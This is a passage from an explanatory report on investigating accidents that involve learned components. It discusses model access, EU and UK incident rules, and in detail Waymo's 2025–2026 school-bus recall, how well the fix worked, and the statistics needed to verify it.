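Accident boards can find faults that appear in no design document. Nobody had designed the path through the equipment rack, and the manufacturer's maintenance tests would not have revealed the pulses. Investigators found the fault by experiment, changing the power and disconnecting parts. They could investigate a learned component in much the same way, but they would lack several things they need.

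The first problem is access to the model. The developer usually holds the weights and the training data, and the board may need the developer's computers and staff to run the model. The board can obtain a file by subpoena, but not the cooperation it needs to run the model properly. Under the party system, it would then depend on the developer, the company with the most to lose, for its central experiment. Even the FAA and its own contractor, L3Harris, disagreed over access to ordinary network logs. Models trained abroad are harder still to investigate, because no treaty like Annex 13 gives the developer's country a role in the investigation.

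Boards also need engineers who can test a model, and they compete for these engineers with companies that pay far more. A board that handles only one or two cases involving a model each year would find it hard to keep its engineers' skills current. It could hire outside specialists for each case, as RAND suggested for aviation, but many of these specialists have worked for the companies under investigation.

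A lack of comparable cases makes even a good experiment harder to interpret. At Fort Totten, some technicians blamed the practice of combining parts from two manufacturers. The NTSB could reject this explanation because 26 other circuits with mixed parts had no detection failures, while all 82 circuits with the dangerous type of pulse used one manufacturer's parts throughout. Vehicles that run the same model share its faults, so comparing them reveals less. A board would need to compare different models in similar situations, and competitors have little reason to provide their models.

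Finally, the board needs a standard for judging the developer. Ryan, Porter and colleagues point out in *What's my role?* (2023) that engineers have not agreed on good practice for making machine learning safe. A board can therefore find that a model was wrong but be unable to say what a careful developer would have done differently. It is also harder to decide who should receive a recommendation when the training data, software libraries and computing services come from different organisations.

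Ryan and colleagues warn that the nearest human operator may become a "liability sink", someone who is blamed for outputs that other people's work produced. A board that cannot examine the model is more likely to blame the operator wrongly, because the operator's actions are easier to establish. In the Tempe crash, the operator was watching her phone, so naming her in the probable cause was justified. Naming her would have been harder to defend if she had been watching the road and had one second to react.

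### What the law requires in late 2026

| Measure | What it would add | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents to national authorities | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Inspectors who investigate without assigning blame | Passed, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
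| AI incident board | Independent investigations across sectors | Proposals only |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread incident or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The rule on alterations would have helped in several of the failures described earlier, where the first repairs changed the evidence.

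The reporting duty leaves large gaps. The provider investigates itself, and nobody has to publish the result. Among the systems covered here, the duty will apply mainly to road-traffic management, as will the Act's logging duty. It also depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is one of the postponed rules, so it probably has little practical effect yet.

The UK inspectors would be closer to an accident board. Under the Act, their purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They could enter premises and demand information. *Models and methods for collision analysis*, a study of how a British road-collision branch might work, notes that the UK had national investigators for aviation, shipping and rail but none for roads, where far more people die. The inspectors would fill only a small part of that gap, because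 they would cover only incidents involving automated vehicles.

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. No country appears to have created one. The closest precedent is the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. It published three reviews, and in one from 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its e-mail service. The board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its part-time members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the US government dismissed all its members while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies.

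### The case against a separate AI board

The main argument against a separate AI board is that nobody knows at the start of an investigation whether a learned component was at fault. After the US ground stop of November 2026, people suspected the FAA's new SMART tool, but engineers found a flood of messages and the evidence pointed to network equipment. An AI board that took charge because of the initial suspicion would have had to hand the case over after that finding, while one that waited for proof would have started after another body had done most of the work.

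A separate board would also split up cases that should be investigated as a whole. In Tempe, the wrong labels mattered because of written rules, a disabled braking system and an inattentive operator. The NTSB looked at all of these, while an AI specialist might have concentrated on the labels. The new board's investigators would have to learn about vehicles, aircraft and markets, which the existing bodies already know. It would also compete with those bodies for the same small group of machine-learning engineers.

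Supporters reply that a board covering every sector would see more cases and could notice the same fault in a car and in a traffic signal. A shared technical unit could provide most of that advantage. It would have the computers and specialists needed to rerun models, and it would store past cases in a common format and lend staff to whichever body leads the investigation. It would need a legal right to obtain models and protection from sudden dismissal, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

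A shared unit would be enough for aviation and rail, which already have investigation boards. It would help less in trading, because the regulators who would borrow its engineers also punish firms, so a firm's lawyers have good reason to tell staff to say as little as possible. The argument for a new no-blame investigator is strongest in trading, whether or not the programs involved use machine learning.

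## Checking that the fix removed the cause

A repair tests the diagnosis behind it. If investigators have found the right cause, removing it should stop the failure for the reason they gave. The reason matters because a failure can also stop by itself. For example, a program that fails only when the clocks go back can run normally for months after a change that fixes nothing.

Engineers can check why the failure no longer occurs by replaying the original input through the repaired software and reading its log. Suppose a car drove past a stopped bus because of a rule about clearing the way, and engineers have given that rule a lower priority. In the replay, the software should again calculate that the car is in the way, but keep it still because of the new priority. If the software no longer calculates that the car is in the way, something else has changed and the replay hasn't tested the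 new priority.

### Filtering, repairing and retraining

| Fix | Example | What may remain | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the trigger | NATS filtered out certain flight plans in 2023 until it had a software fix | The fault, which another trigger can reach | Service for harmless inputs that match the filter |
| Repair the fault | Engineers change the priority of a written rule | Other faults with the same effect | Functions that relied on the old behaviour |
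| Retrain the model | Engineers add pictures of buses at dusk | The same error on inputs unlike the new pictures | Any output, since nearly every weight may change |

Blocking the trigger is often the best first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. In April 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took a similar step when it changed its operations as the interim remedy in a recall of 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

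After a repair or retraining, engineers run regression tests, which rerun cases the old version handled correctly to find any the new version gets wrong. They need to compare the versions case by case. Suppose an old model passes 9,600 of 10,000 stored cases and a retrained one passes 9,700. The new model may have corrected 250 errors and introduced 150 others. If those 150 include most of the cases with stopped school buses, the new model is more dangerous despite its higher pass rate.

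Engineers also have to test the whole system, because a change to one component can cause a failure in the next. This appears to have happened at Waymo in 2025.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) is extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

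The school district in Austin, Texas, later released videos of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of a new Waymo software release, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report on the Atlanta incident |
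| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software update in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a wrong answer from remote assistance |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 on whether the update worked |

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long contained features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

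The filing does not specify whether the prediction method was learned. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, since the driver of a bus with children boarding will soon want to move, and correctly predicting this could activate the rule. In that case, testing the predictions alone would have shown an improvement. Engineers would have had to test the predictions and the rule together at a stopped school bus to find the fault.

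With the fix, clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The Atlanta incident fits this diagnosis well because the car had stopped near the front corner of the bus and could have seemed to be blocking it.

The old rule also had a purpose, so regression tests should include ambulances and fire engines. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). A police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and officials said the delay had not significantly affected the response. Nothing published connects this incident to the school-bus update, but it shows that a stationary car can delay an emergency vehicle.

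### Incidents the diagnosis does not explain

In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven either had another cause or had not been connected to the behaviour by Waymo. Austin's count also starts a month before the August release reached most cars.

*The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Phil Koopman, says that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or slowed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's transport director also said some had not stopped. A rule that makes a waiting car move off cannot explain those violations. The update may have fixed them too, because it included what the filing calls other enhancements to behaviour around school buses. But Waymo did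 not describe these enhancements, so outsiders cannot match each violation to a repair.

Changing several things at once also makes it harder to test whether the diagnosis was right, as it did with Uber's revised software after the Tempe crash. Waymo's engineers can separate the effects of such changes by switching them off one at a time in a simulator.

Austin counted five more violations after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that the updates were in place. These are weak evidence against the remedy because some cars ran the old software until 17 November. An investigator needs to know which version each car was running, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for this.

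Later violations are stronger evidence of whether a fix worked. Austin's school district issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

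### The remote assistant's answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was facing the other way and loading children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

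The cause given in the recall filing does not fit this event well. The car was in a lane for oncoming traffic, so it was not in the bus's way, and its question was about the bus's signals. Investigators could test this with two reruns. The first would change the answer to "Yes". If the car then stayed still, the wrong answer would pass the but-for test. The second would keep the "No" but switch off the rule about clearing the way. If the car still drove on, that rule would not have been a necessary cause.

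Judging by the published evidence, the wrong answer a person gave in January was probably a second cause. The evidence also suggests that Waymo had defined the problem too narrowly. The hazard is a car passing a bus while children may be crossing, but the recall dealt with only one reason a car might do that. In the recalled software, a calculation about blocking the bus could end a legally required stop, and in January one person's answer could end it too. A broader definition would have led engineers to list everything that could end the stop.

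The software needed help to establish whether the signals were active, even though it was daylight and the weather was clear. If it often had difficulty with the signals, that could also explain some of the cases in which cars never stopped. Waymo could check by running the recordings from those cars through its perception software.

Changing how the car uses the answer might be safer than retraining the agents. A wrong "No" could lead to a child's death, which is far worse than the short delay from a wrong "Yes". Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "No", or keep the car still for as long as its own sensors detect a stop arm. Either change would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus with a broken arm.

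School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence in its headline. The NTSB's preliminary report says that a human agent gave the car a wrong answer, but the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Blaming the agent would also not explain why the car needed the agent's help or why one wrong answer was enough for it to pass the bus.

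### Waymo's account and the two investigations

Waymo says it validated the update before installing it. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the changes had improved performance around school buses to a level "better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He also said Waymo cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. Waymo reports no collisions in the school-bus incidents.

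Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If its cars are safer for pedestrians, removing them for eight hours a day would shift some trips to more dangerous drivers. Koopman suggested the narrower restriction of avoiding scheduled bus stops at pick-up times. Waymo could have done this with much less disruption to its service, and it would have protected children even if the diagnosis was wrong.

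NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query could lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes.

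The NTSB's investigation was still open in late 2026. When it began in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in 1,000 encounters, and its maker claims that an update has made this ten times rarer. The starting rate is invented because Waymo has not published the real one. To be 95% confident that the rate is now below one in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure (by the 3/*p* rule), or more encounters if any failures occur.

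| Failures seen | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The maker has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans 30,000 encounters but extends the test to 47,400 if one failure occurs, an update that leaves the failure rate at exactly one in 10,000 will pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

A good update can also fail this test. An update with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. For an 80% chance of passing, the maker needs an update with a true failure rate of about one in 134,000.

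Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At 3,000 a week, a test of 30,000 encounters would take ten school weeks. Austin had about 200 of the roughly 3,000 cars. If it had a similar share of the encounters, the same test in Austin alone would take about four school years.

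Showing that an update has failed takes much less data. If the failure rate were still one in 1,000, the fleet would produce about three failures in the first week. The parking-lot test was too small to reliably show even that. If the two cars made 240 passes in four hours, they had only a 21% chance of producing at least one failure at that rate.

### What before-and-after counts leave out

Austin recorded 19 violations in the 12 weeks to 14 November, and five more in the eight weeks from 17 November to mid-January. That looks like a fall from 1.6 a week to 0.6. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be only about a 4% chance of five or fewer of the 24 violations falling in the later period.

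But schools close for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If they were closed for three of those eight weeks, the later rate was about 0.9 per school week, and chance alone would produce such a split about 23% of the time. Austin's counts are therefore weak evidence that the November update helped.

Austin had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March, only one more than by mid-January, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At 0.9 a week, the city would probably have issued about seven in that time. Something probably reduced the violations after mid-January, perhaps another software change or new instructions for remote assistants, but Waymo has not published enough detail to show what.

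Waymo's exposure also changed when it started service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in late February 2026, so its national count of violations could rise even if each car became safer. *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) reports that in August the city's high-school pupils began boarding at hub stops instead of on neighbourhood streets. Waymo's cars may now meet fewer stopped buses in Austin, which could explain part of its record since March.

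The share of violations that people notice and report also changes. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo violations, and the district searched its video only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If people notice half of all violations before a scandal and all of them afterwards, an update that halves the true rate will appear to have done nothing. An update that does nothing can also appear to lower the rate if the company expands into cities whose buses have no cameras, because violations there produce no citations.

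NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, but the rate may still have fallen. Waymo's cars had the faulty release for about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents until the query opened, most could fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped by three-quarters. The finding does show that the incidents continued and that NHTSA counted more than Austin's tickets, at least 19 of which were for violations before 17 November. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

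The comparison with human drivers also depends on how many stopped school buses each car meets. Koopman divides 24 violations by 200 Waymo cars to get 12%, against about 1% for Austin's human drivers. But a robotaxi works for much of the day, and if it meets 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car, the difference disappears. His point about repeat offences is stronger. About 98% of drivers who received a ticket in one semester did not get a second, whereas Waymo's cars kept committing the violation after its engineers knew about it. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car has encountered, which is needed to test either side's claim.

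### A checklist for a claimed fix

1. **Replay the original case.** The old version should fail and the new one should pass, and the log should show that it passed for the stated reason. For Waymo, the original cases include all the recorded violations, not just the 12 that it linked to the recall.
2. **Test nearby cases.** Engineers should vary the car's direction, the make of bus, the light and the traffic, and include a wrong answer from remote assistance.
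3. **Re-test other behaviour.** A car that now waits for school buses should still make way for an ambulance and drive past an empty parked bus. Engineers should examine every case that the old version passed and the new one fails, even if the average score has improved.
4. **State a failure rate in advance.** The company should publish the target, the number of encounters, the method of counting and the consequence of missing the target. For example, it could promise fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters, count failures from its cars' own recordings during school terms, and keep the cars away from scheduled bus stops until they have met the target.
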